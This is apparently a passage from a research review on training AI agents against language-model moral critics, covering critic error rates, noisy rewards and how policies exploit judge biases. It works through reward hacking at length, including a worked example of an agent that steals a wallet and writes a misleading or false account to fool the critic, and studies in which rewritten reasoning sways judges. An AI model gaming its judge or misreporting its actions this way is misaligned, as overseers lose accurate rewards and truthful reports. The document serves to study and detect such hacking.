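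At λ = 2, the agent leaves the wallet alone if the error rate is below 25% and takes it if the rate is higher. The designer can compensate for a higher error rate by raising λ, but this also raises the average penalty for harmless steps. At an error rate of 40% and λ = 5, that penalty is 2 per step.

The calculation treats each verdict as an independent random draw, but when the whole run uses one template, many of the errors recur in the same situations. For example, across 100 situations with an unattended wallet, a critic using one template might always excuse theft in ten and judge the other 90 correctly. It detects 90% of thefts, but taking the wallet in those ten situations carries no penalty at any λ. An agent that can tell these ten from the other 90 learns to take the wallet there. An agent that can't distinguish them learns from the average penalty and leaves every wallet alone.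 If the same 10% error were sampling noise spread over all the situations, both agents would leave every wallet alone.

### What flip rates imply for J

Nobody knows the true error rate of a moral critic, but its flip rate offers a rough way in. Suppose two wordings of a case each produce errors at rate e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them leads the critic astray, which happens at rate d = 2e(1 − e). Then 1 − 2d = (1 − 2e)², and

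J = √(1 − 2d)

The four models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed 7.5% of their verdicts after surface edits and 24.3% after rewritten narration. These rates imply error rates of about 4% and 14%, which give J = 0.92 and J = 0.72. The λ at which taking the wallet and leaving it earn the same reward rises from 1 to about 1.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. By this estimate, a designer who had set λ at 2 would lose only some safety margin.

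These values are only an illustration. The models chose among five labels, and many of their flips didn't change whether the narrator was to blame, which makes J look too low. More seriously, the formula misses mistakes that a critic makes under every wording. A critic that excuses the wallet however the case is worded gets a J of 1. If a shared mistake also reverses the verdict on 10% of cases whatever the wording, J falls from 0.92 to 0.92 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.74, but the flip rate stays at 7.5%. The formula's J is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

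J may be lower for the moral classifier that steered the Jiminy Cricket agents. It got 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions right, so J would be about 0.27 if both kinds of error were equally common. Most of the actions in the games were probably easier to judge than the test questions.

### Slower, stalled or reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty reward only slows training or changes where it ends. In their simplest model, every answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and p is the share of bad ones. The average reward of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ within the group, so the gap that drives learning is J/σ. The share of bad answers then changes at the rate

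dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, nothing pushes it either way, and if J is negative, bad answers take over.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training without noise, which is the figure their equation gives when half the answers are bad. With an error rate of 25% in both directions, learning runs at about a third of its noise-free speed when one answer in ten is bad, and at about a ninth when one in a hundred is. As the answers improve, clean rewards become nearly uniform, which shrinks σ and enlarges the remaining differences. Noisy rewards keep varying, so noise slows learning most when bad answers are rare.

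They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the results of the automatic checks. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each row of the table averages five runs.

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
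| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In every row, learning went in the direction the theory predicts, but not at the predicted speed. With a J of −0.1 the model lost almost all its ability, whereas with a J of +0.3 it improved only a little. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and received no reward, making the effective J lower than −0.1. Training also stopped after two passes through the data, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

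At J = 0.3, rejecting good programs did less damage than accepting bad ones. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the last errors disappear, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite order. Their main equation explains the result better. About 87% of the untrained model's programs were bad, so a checker that accepts 70% of bad programs gives many answers in each group a random reward, which raises σ. If all the problems were equally hard, learning would start less than half as fast as with the other kind of error. By the same equation, the ranking reverses when bad answers are rare. A moral critic would therefore do more damage by excusing bad actions while misconduct is common, and by condemning harmless ones once misconduct is rare.

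Rad and colleagues' description of the positive-J case as "rate, not fate" also depends on two features of their setup. First, they switched off the penalty that many training runs apply for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty on, their theory predicts that p settles at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers the final result. Second, the checker supplied the whole reward. In the wallet example the agent also earns money, and the outcome changes when λJ drops below the gain, which happens at J = 0.5 when λ = 2. An agent that is also rewarded for a task can therefore learn the wrong behaviour even when its critic is right far more often than not.

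Some models improve even when J is zero. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with correct rewards and with random ones. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8% to 71.0% with correct rewards and to 57.5% with random ones. On logic puzzles, it rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards and to 10.2% with random ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at maths, fell from 32.5% to 26.8% on the maths problems with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help only where a model is already competent. Gupta and Joshi describe the cause as unsettled. Chat models have already learned a good deal about ordinary morality, so one might behave better after training even if its moral critic's verdicts were uninformative. A comparison run with random verdicts would show how much of the improvement occurs without an informative critic.

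### The same error rate, arranged differently

J depends on how often a critic errs, but not on where the errors fall. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three tests, and flipped 10% of the test results in four different ways. The best validation reward was 0.900 without flips. It was 0.854 when they flipped results individually, 0.864 when they flipped all the results for one answer together, 0.893 when they flipped one test for the whole group of answers, and 0.891 when they flipped all the results for the group together.

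Part of this follows from the algebra. Flipping every result in a group reverses each comparison without changing its size. If this happens 10% of the time, the learning signal averages 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 80%, of the clean one. Flipping individual answers changes how they rank against each other, and dividing by the standard deviation then distorts the comparisons rather than simply scaling them. Most of the four-way comparison rests on one or two runs per setting and only 90 validation problems. Flipping whole groups up to 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one point on average, but the margin of error at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

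A critic that judges each answer in a separate call makes a separate sampling error on each one, which is the more damaging arrangement. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, a setup much closer to a critic. In a single run with each judge, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward it gave kept rising while the true reward fell.

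The flips in these experiments changed each time a prompt reappeared, so they resemble ε more than c or u. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors that stay attached to particular programming tasks, because real test suites contain such errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests errors that depend on the answer, using arithmetic with decimals. Random errors slowed training but left the final result about the same. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format also caused only a delay, because the model stopped using that format.

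Accepting wrong answers did more harm. A checker that passed any answer close enough to the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and training stalled at a mediocre level. A checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" drove performance almost to zero, although it had accepted few wrong answers at the start. The damage depended on which of the checker's errors the model could find and trigger repeatedly.

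Gupta and Joshi also conclude, across their 58 studies, that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. J alone does not easily explain some of their evidence. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, whereas judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the two error rates were equal, 81% accuracy would mean J = 0.62, and training should only have been slower. J can also change with the answers being judged. One judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

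None of these controlled experiments used moral verdicts. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The arithmetic linking J to the direction of learning doesn't depend on the subject, so the sign of the effect should carry over to moral verdicts, but the tolerance figures are much less likely to. For an ambiguous dilemma, J depends on whose judgment counts as true, whereas in mathematics a separate check can establish which answers are right. The errors also probably differ, since a moral critic's mistakes tend to depend on wording and type of case more than on chance.

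### Testing a critic before training

A training run costs much more than a few hundred extra verdicts, so it is worth checking beforehand whether the critic's scores contain anything beyond noise. In *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's signal with the noise of re-scoring and used the result to reject rewards. When they used a factuality judge's scores to select pairs of better and worse answers, they also discarded any pair whose scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge's own variability could produce a gap that small.

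In a simple version of such a test, the critic rates eight answers to one prompt five times each, from 0 to 10. Suppose the five ratings of each answer have a variance of 1.0, and the eight average ratings have a variance of 0.64. Noise accounts for 1.0/5 = 0.20 of that 0.64, which leaves 0.44 for real differences between the answers. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single rating is then 0.44/1.0 = 0.44. If training used one rating per answer as the reward, only 0.44/1.44, or 31%, of the reward variance within the group would come from real differences between the answers.

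The answers must come from the same prompt, because GRPO only compares answers within a group. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that judges can detect differences between prompts well but differences between answers to the same prompt poorly. A moral critic could score well on a test that mixes prompts by separating clearly wrong acts from harmless ones, yet be unable to rank eight ways of handling a found wallet. The paper tested how well judges choose the best answer and did not train a model, so applying its findings to reinforcement learning is an analogy.

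Re-scoring the identical prompt measures only ε. The errors c and u repeat on every call, so they count as signal, and a critic with a strong, consistent bias passes the test easily. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* instead rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and treats the spread of the scores as the size of the judge's error. It then checks whether that spread is large compared with the true differences within a group. This spread includes u but not c, which is the same under every wording.

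Comparing different judges reveals some of the remaining noise. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) treats low agreement between judges as a sign of high reward noise. Its eight judges ranked differently on the cases where they disagreed, and none of them reliably matched the adjudicated label. The judges were deciding whether sources support a claim, so the adjudicator had something definite to check.

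Passing a test of this kind doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhang and colleagues measured how much judges' rulings on the same medical and scientific answers varied over five repeats and across strict, neutral and permissive instructions. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more stable than True/False verdicts in seven of eight settings on both measures. Across all the formats tested, higher-quality judgments did not always train better policies, partly because the number of ties also matters.

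### Tied scores

The policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts for such groups zero-variance prompts, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of prompts whose rewards vary. Zhang and colleagues also count tied pairs of answers. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%, although the group still produces a learning signal.

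Yes/no verdicts often give every answer in a group the same reward, and they make the remaining groups sensitive to single errors. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with two possible rewards, the size of an answer's adjustment depends only on the group's mix of verdicts. If the critic accepts seven answers and rejects one, the rejected answer gets −√7 (about −2.65) and each accepted answer gets +0.38. The single rejection therefore has seven times the effect of each acceptance, even if it is a mistake.

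Suppose a policy has nearly learned not to take wallets and does so only 1% of the time, while its critic gets 5% of verdicts wrong. About 8% of groups of eight answers then contain a theft, but about 34% contain at least one mistaken verdict, so most of the differences in reward that reach training are mistakes. Random mistakes make training noisier without pushing the policy in any particular direction. But if the mistakes fall mostly on answers with a certain phrase, training steadily removes the phrase.

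Finer scores reduce ties, and *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes it a design principle that rewards should vary whenever answers differ in quality. The variation has to reflect quality. A low rate of ties is no evidence that a critic can judge, because a critic that tossed a coin for each of eight answers would give them all the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

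Ties have a different effect when the reward also includes task success. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to plan solutions to problems, proves that if a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks the answers exactly as task success does. In the town, if the critic rules all eight attempts "acceptable", their rewards differ only by how much money they brought in, so training favours the ones that took the wallet.

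## Which biases in the verdicts can a policy learn to exploit?

A policy can exploit a critic's error if two conditions hold. The error has to persist across calls, so that the same behaviour keeps earning the same undeserved reward. It also has to depend on something the policy can change, such as where the agent goes, what it does or what it writes.

The table applies both conditions to the errors and framing effects covered so far. A fixed-menu agent picks from actions someone else has written, as in a text game with listed choices. The last column covers a language model that also writes the account the critic reads.

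| Source of error | Persists across calls? | Fixed-menu agent | Agent that writes its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest noise | No | Can't exploit it | Can't exploit it |
| General leniency of the template | Yes | Only by changing how many verdicts it receives | Same |
| Option order, labels, polarity of the question | Yes | By seeking out close cases | Also by making a case look close |
| Persona given to the critic | Yes | By seeking out actions this persona excuses | Also by writing to suit the persona |
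| Hints about the expected answer | Yes | Only where the environment's text contains them | By writing them |
| Narrator, tone, length, justification | Yes | Can't change them | By choosing them |

A policy can't change the template's wording or option order, but it can exploit their effects. A question's form mostly changes verdicts that are close to a tie, so with a template that favours "acceptable", the critic will accept doubtful acts but still judge blatant ones wrong. The policy can then steer towards doubtful situations or describe a blatant theft as a doubtful one. Such descriptions also work against a critic that samples its answers. If a description lowers the chance of "wrong" from 90% to 50%, the average penalty falls by almost half, even though each verdict is still a random draw.

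### Choosing from a fixed menu

An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, as in the MACHIAVELLI games, can't reword a theft to make it sound better. It can only learn which thefts already get the wrong verdict under the prompt template. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on the benchmark's labels to detect types of harm, and these caught about 90% of harmful choices on average. A policy trained against classifiers like these would find that roughly one harmful choice in ten carries no penalty.

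The agent trained with a moral penalty used a different classifier, and the penalty reduced some types of harm more than others. Relative to 100 for random play, it lowered killing from 162 to 102 and trespassing from 197 to 102, but non-physical harm only from 185 to 124 and unfairness only from 172 to 121. One would expect this pattern if the classifier missed non-physical harm more often than killing and the agent had learned to exploit those misses. But different penalty weights, or games that award more points for some kinds of harm, could also produce it.

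Mujtaba and colleagues did not test whether the agent learned to seek out the classifier's errors or came across them by chance. The games' expert labels could be used to check whether the classifier missed a larger share of the harmful actions the trained agent took than of all the harmful actions available to it. The Jiminy Cricket results leave the same question open, since either explanation could account for the agents' extra misbehaviour under the language model's penalty.

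### Writing the account

An agent that writes its own account has many more ways to influence the verdict. In the simulated town, taking the wallet earns 1 point and the norm weight λ is 2. Suppose the critic judges the plain account "I took the wallet from the bench" to be wrong 90% of the time, and mistakenly flags leaving the wallet 10% of the time. The average reward is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8 for taking the wallet and 0 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2 for leaving it, so the agent learns to leave it.

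Now suppose the critic judges the account "I picked up the wallet to keep it safe" to be "wrong" only 40% of the time. Taking the wallet then gives an average reward of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than −0.2, so the agent learns to take the wallet and describe it this way, even though the critic hasn't changed and the agent still keeps the money.

If q is the chance that the critic condemns the theft and f is the chance that it wrongly flags leaving the wallet, taking pays better whenever

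q < f + 1/λ

With f = 0.1 and λ = 2, the threshold is 0.6. Raising λ to 5 lowers it to 0.3, and the favourable account no longer works, since the reward is now −1 for taking the wallet and −0.5 for leaving it. But no value of λ brings the threshold below f, so taking the wallet always gets a higher reward than leaving it if the agent's account makes the theft look equally innocent. The agent may also learn to describe leaving the wallet so well that the critic never flags it. At λ = 2, the reward for leaving would then be 0, still less than the 0.2 for taking the wallet and giving the favourable account.

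Youden's index J, which measures a critic's accuracy, depends on the accounts the critic reads. With plain accounts, the critic misses 10% of thefts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless acts, so J is 0.8. With favourable accounts, it misses 60% of thefts and J falls to 0.3. A designer who measures J before training, when few accounts are favourable, will get a value close to 0.8.

The policy can find the favourable account without any insight into the critic. Suppose it initially takes the wallet in half of its attempts and writes the favourable account for one theft in twenty. The average reward is then −0.475. Plain thefts score 0.325 below this average, and leaving the wallet scores 0.275 above it. Thefts with the favourable account make up only 2.5% of attempts, but they score 0.675 above the average, so training reinforces them most strongly whenever they occur. They still beat the average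 by about 0.4 once the agent has learned to leave most wallets. But they become rarer as the agent takes fewer wallets, and if they disappear before training has reinforced them enough, the agent stays honest.

A drop from 0.9 to 0.4 is larger than the average effects in studies of moral verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit disputes, adding sentences in the narrator's favour flipped about 10% of verdicts, and sentences in which narrators defended themselves made verdicts less favourable to them. But the researchers wrote these sentences without feedback from the model, whereas a policy tries thousands of accounts and repeats those that get higher rewards. If only 2% of possible accounts fool the critic, 100 independent attempts will include at least one of them 87% of the time. Average effects are therefore a poor guide to what a policy could find.

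The reward also doesn't require the account to be true. The agent could omit that the owner was standing ten metres away, or falsely claim to have called the police. Having a program write the facts from the game state would prevent this, and the policy would then write only its justification. The justification alone may still sway some judges. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of model judges in general, researchers rewrote the written reasoning of web-browsing agents without changing their actions, and judges became much more likely to accept failed attempts as successes.

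Models that judge computer code also react to cues unrelated to its quality. For *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code after adding cues such as an appeal to authority or a remark that one version was refined. Several cues pulled judges towards the option the cue favoured, raising accuracy when that option was the right one and lowering it when it wasn't. An irrelevant distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. The cues were in the judge's instructions, which a policy couldn't have changed, but a policy could write some of them into its answer, such as a claim that the answer is the refined version.

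### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers knew this problem from reward models trained on people's preferences before chat models became common as judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) studies over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score on an imperfect measure after the score has stopped tracking what the designers wanted. Reward hacking is a broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the problem also occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Its experiments in small grid worlds suggest that the problem comes from optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model, and that better exploration alone may not fix it.

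With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell when hacking begins, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a judge. They write a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. (J is a score in this formula, not Youden's index.) Reward hacking means that the average of B rises during training while the average of r_true stalls or falls. Since neither can be observed separately, they built a reward whose parts are known:

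J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

The reward is J_unbiased + αb, where J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score against a rubric, b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. For example, if the feature is self-praise, an answer that scores 0.4 with the ordinary judge but praises itself gets 0.9 and beats a plain answer that scores 0.8. The "unbiased" judge still has its own biases, so its score is only a reference point.

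The tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, so these results concern model judges in general, not moral verdicts. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The four planted features were particular words, a particular output format, blessing phrases and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy never learned to use blessing phrases when following instructions or the planted format when answering health questions, probably because these features were rare in its answers.

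Wang and colleagues placed the onset of hacking at the first step where the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. To measure how the feature was related to good answers before any hacking, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. If 20% of successful and 30% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7), or 0.58.

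| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

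Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Training that rewards good answers makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. With only six runs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

Honest accounts of decent behaviour probably mention concern for other people more often than honest accounts of theft do, so ordinary training would already make expressions of concern more common. If a moral critic gives extra credit for them, a policy might learn to exploit this bias early.

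Training without a planted bias raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. The two runs with a planted bias toward self-praise ended furthest below those final scores, even though hacking began last in them. The health runs with a bias toward particular words or blessing phrases still finished slightly above the untrained model's 42.8.

Once the policy had found a feature, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but managed the required format in only 66% of attempts, and the format spread much more slowly than the other features. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Most language models can easily write "I was worried about the owner", so a policy that discovered such a phrase could probably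 soon use it in every answer.

### Detecting the onset

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. For each answer, it sees the training step, prompt, rubric, answer and total score, but not the separate clean and biased scores. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down when it emerged. It can also end its search without raising an alarm.

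The better of its two versions caught the hacking in all six runs and misdated it by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. General-purpose coding agents also caught all six but were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three. A single answer that mentions concern for the owner looks normal, and is suspicious only when nearly all late answers do the same. Because all six test runs contained hacking, the comparison shows how accurately the detectors date it but not how often they would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also contained only one planted bias, whereas a real critic is likely to have several that change together.

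### Errors that a judge already has

Planted biases are simpler than the ones judges have naturally. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for natural ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used medical and science questions, so this too is evidence about model judges in general. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then re-marked the answers against the same rubrics.

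To measure exploitation, they take the criteria that the judge newly marks as met at each checkpoint and compute the share, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 and all three members reject only the one with weight 2, the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

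With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

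Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, which many developers might consider good enough. That figure covers all criteria on the untrained policy's answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the exploitation rate. But developers relying on it would have had little reason to expect that, by the end of training, most of the policy's new credit would be undeserved.

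Mahmoud and colleagues classified the mistakes behind more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. The second kind of mistake is a familiar risk with moral accounts. For example, a critic given "I kept the wallet safe" may credit the agent with meaning to return it, although the agent didn't say so.

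Even with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, models that judged by the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models that judged without one preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less relevant and wordier. A policy can exploit a gap in the rubric even when the judge applies it correctly.

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.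 Under the weak judge, it stopped narrowing in mid-training, at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores did not reveal a problem. The method needs a written rubric, so it doesn't directly apply to a critic that only answers "wrong" or "acceptable".

### A model trained on its own moral judgments

An experiment at Google DeepMind used a reward closer to moral verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to write better moral arguments, hoping it would also judge better. The model was both policy and critic, and its reward came from its own comparisons of how good its arguments about dilemmas were, not from verdicts on whether an action was wrong.

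The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model found scenes in which two duties conflict and translated each scene into a premise and two duties, written as logical statements. A logic solver then checked that, given the premise, either duty could be fulfilled but not both. This check ruled out dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156 of 185. Each remaining dilemma had one prompt for each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, for a total of 780 prompts. Each prompt asked for an argument from its framework.

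The policy was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4 E4B. For each prompt, training worked as follows:

- The model writes eight answers, each with hidden reasoning followed by a visible argument.
- The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons. It considers 15 aspects of argument quality, and only its overall preference counts.
- If its preference changes when the order is reversed, the pair counts as a tie. Position bias can't then favour one of the two answers.
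- A statistical model turns the wins, losses and ties into a strength s for each answer.
- A penalty of 0.3 for each standard deviation by which an answer is longer than the group's average gives the reward r.
- The policy learns from the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward of the other seven.

An answer with strength 0.5 that is one standard deviation longer than average gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the rewards of the other seven answers average −0.1, its advantage is 0.3. Training adjusted only the visible argument and went through the dilemmas twice.

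The critic performed reasonably well at the start. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it preferred the one that people rated higher in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders. A model with several times as many parameters reached 80.4%. But the small critic left a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its preference changed with the order, while the larger model left 10.7% undecided.

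### What the reward selected

The answers moved towards a style suited to giving verdicts. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, sentences became shorter, and bullet points replaced numbered lists. Of the style features that changed in every run, "must" and "should" had the strongest link to reward. Across features, the link with reward correlated at 0.61 with the size of the change, so the policy mostly moved towards the style the critic preferred.

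The model learned a style that sounded decisive and depended little on the ethical framework. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that 86% of the features changed in the same direction under all five frameworks. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in answers that were supposed to argue as Kant would.

Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compares an answer only with the seven others in its group, so it can't stop all eight from growing together. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think the growth was mostly a by-product of the new style and of training only the visible text, not a deliberate way round the penalty. Any control that only compares answers within a group has the same weakness. For example, it couldn't detect a misleading phrase that appeared in every account of a theft in the group.

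They then tested the policy on MoralChoice and two other benchmarks it hadn't trained on. ELEPHANT uses posts from people seeking advice, and MORABLES asks which of five morals fits a fable.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas where the verdict changes with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that avoids a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
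| Siding with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on option order. But it accepted the user's premises more often and did slightly worse on the fables. It was about as likely as before to side with whoever told the story.

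### Why consistency rose without better judgment

The training never rewarded the policy for giving the same verdict on a dilemma in both option orders. The policy probably did so because it had become more decisive, since option order mainly affects choices that are close to a tie. Suppose a model picks option A 55% of the time when A comes first and 45% when A comes second. If it answers once in each order, the two answers will differ about half the time. Training that raises these rates to 95% and 93% cuts the disagreement to about 11%, whether or not A is the better option. Consistency measures compare a model's answers only with one another, so they can't show whether the answers are right. For example, a critic that called every action acceptable would be perfectly consistent but have a J of zero.

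De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that decisiveness and acceptance of framing might rise together because a model that has learned to reach a verdict needs a premise, and the user's is the easiest to use. They haven't tested this, but it fits what happened when they gave the untrained model four worked examples. Its verdicts became more consistent without better judgment. Examples chosen to encourage direct, independent answers cut order flips to 2.1%, lower than training did, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. With random examples, flips fell to 4.3% and acceptance of framing rose to 81.4%.

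The gain in consistency didn't carry over to the model's work as a critic. After training, its preference between two human-written arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people as often as before. A developer who chose a critic by how consistent its moral verdicts stay when the options are reordered would have preferred the trained model. An agent that writes its own accounts might then have found that model easier to persuade, because it was more willing to accept the narrator's premises. This is an inference, as nobody has trained an agent against the model.

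The results come from one small model, with a single training run for each configuration. The confidence intervals reflect variation between test items, not between training runs, and a difference of three points on the fables or two on framing could well vary from run to run. Two variant runs, one using artificial dilemmas and the other also training the hidden reasoning, support the main pattern. Both reduced order flips about as much as the main run did and sided with the narrator more often.

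The evaluated model itself scored whether replies accepted the user's framing. It found this in 5.2% of the untrained model's replies, while a larger model from the same family found it in 54.3%. The larger model also recorded an increase after training, of 4.3 points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the level. Because the model answered the benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, some of the original order flips were probably retest noise, which also falls when a model becomes more decisive. No run used a separate, fixed critic, so the verdict-giving style could come from a model judging itself or from rewarding argument quality in general.

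### Agents that act over many steps

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent over many steps on a language model's moral verdicts and then measured whether it exploits framing. The closest is by Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*. The agents were language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect and each does better in any single round by defecting. Their opponent copied the agent's previous move. The reward was

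R = R_env + 0.5 × R_reasoning

where R_env is the payoff from the game and R_reasoning is a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the agent's written moral reasoning. The judge scored four things, including whether the reasoning supported the chosen action and whether the agent seemed to be gaming the test. This is an agent that writes its own account, since most of the score depends on what it writes.

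Singh studied whether moral training helps agents resist prompts to act immorally, and didn't measure whether the agents exploited the judge. Exploitation would also have been hard to see in this setup, because the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training and so rarely had a defection to justify.

Singh lists ways the agents could have gamed the reward. They might have learned features the judge scores highly, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories, without changing what they do. They might also have moved towards the judge's moral views, which nobody had checked against people's. A control run that replaced the judge's scores with random numbers produced none of the resistance to immoral prompts, so the scores contained some useful information. But Singh points out that the agents may have learned other things as well.

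Singh suspects that the smallest model, with about 2 billion parameters, learned to talk morally without acting morally, because the judge gave its reasoning almost the same score every time. This is weak evidence of gaming, since a nearly constant reward does little to change a policy's actions or its language.

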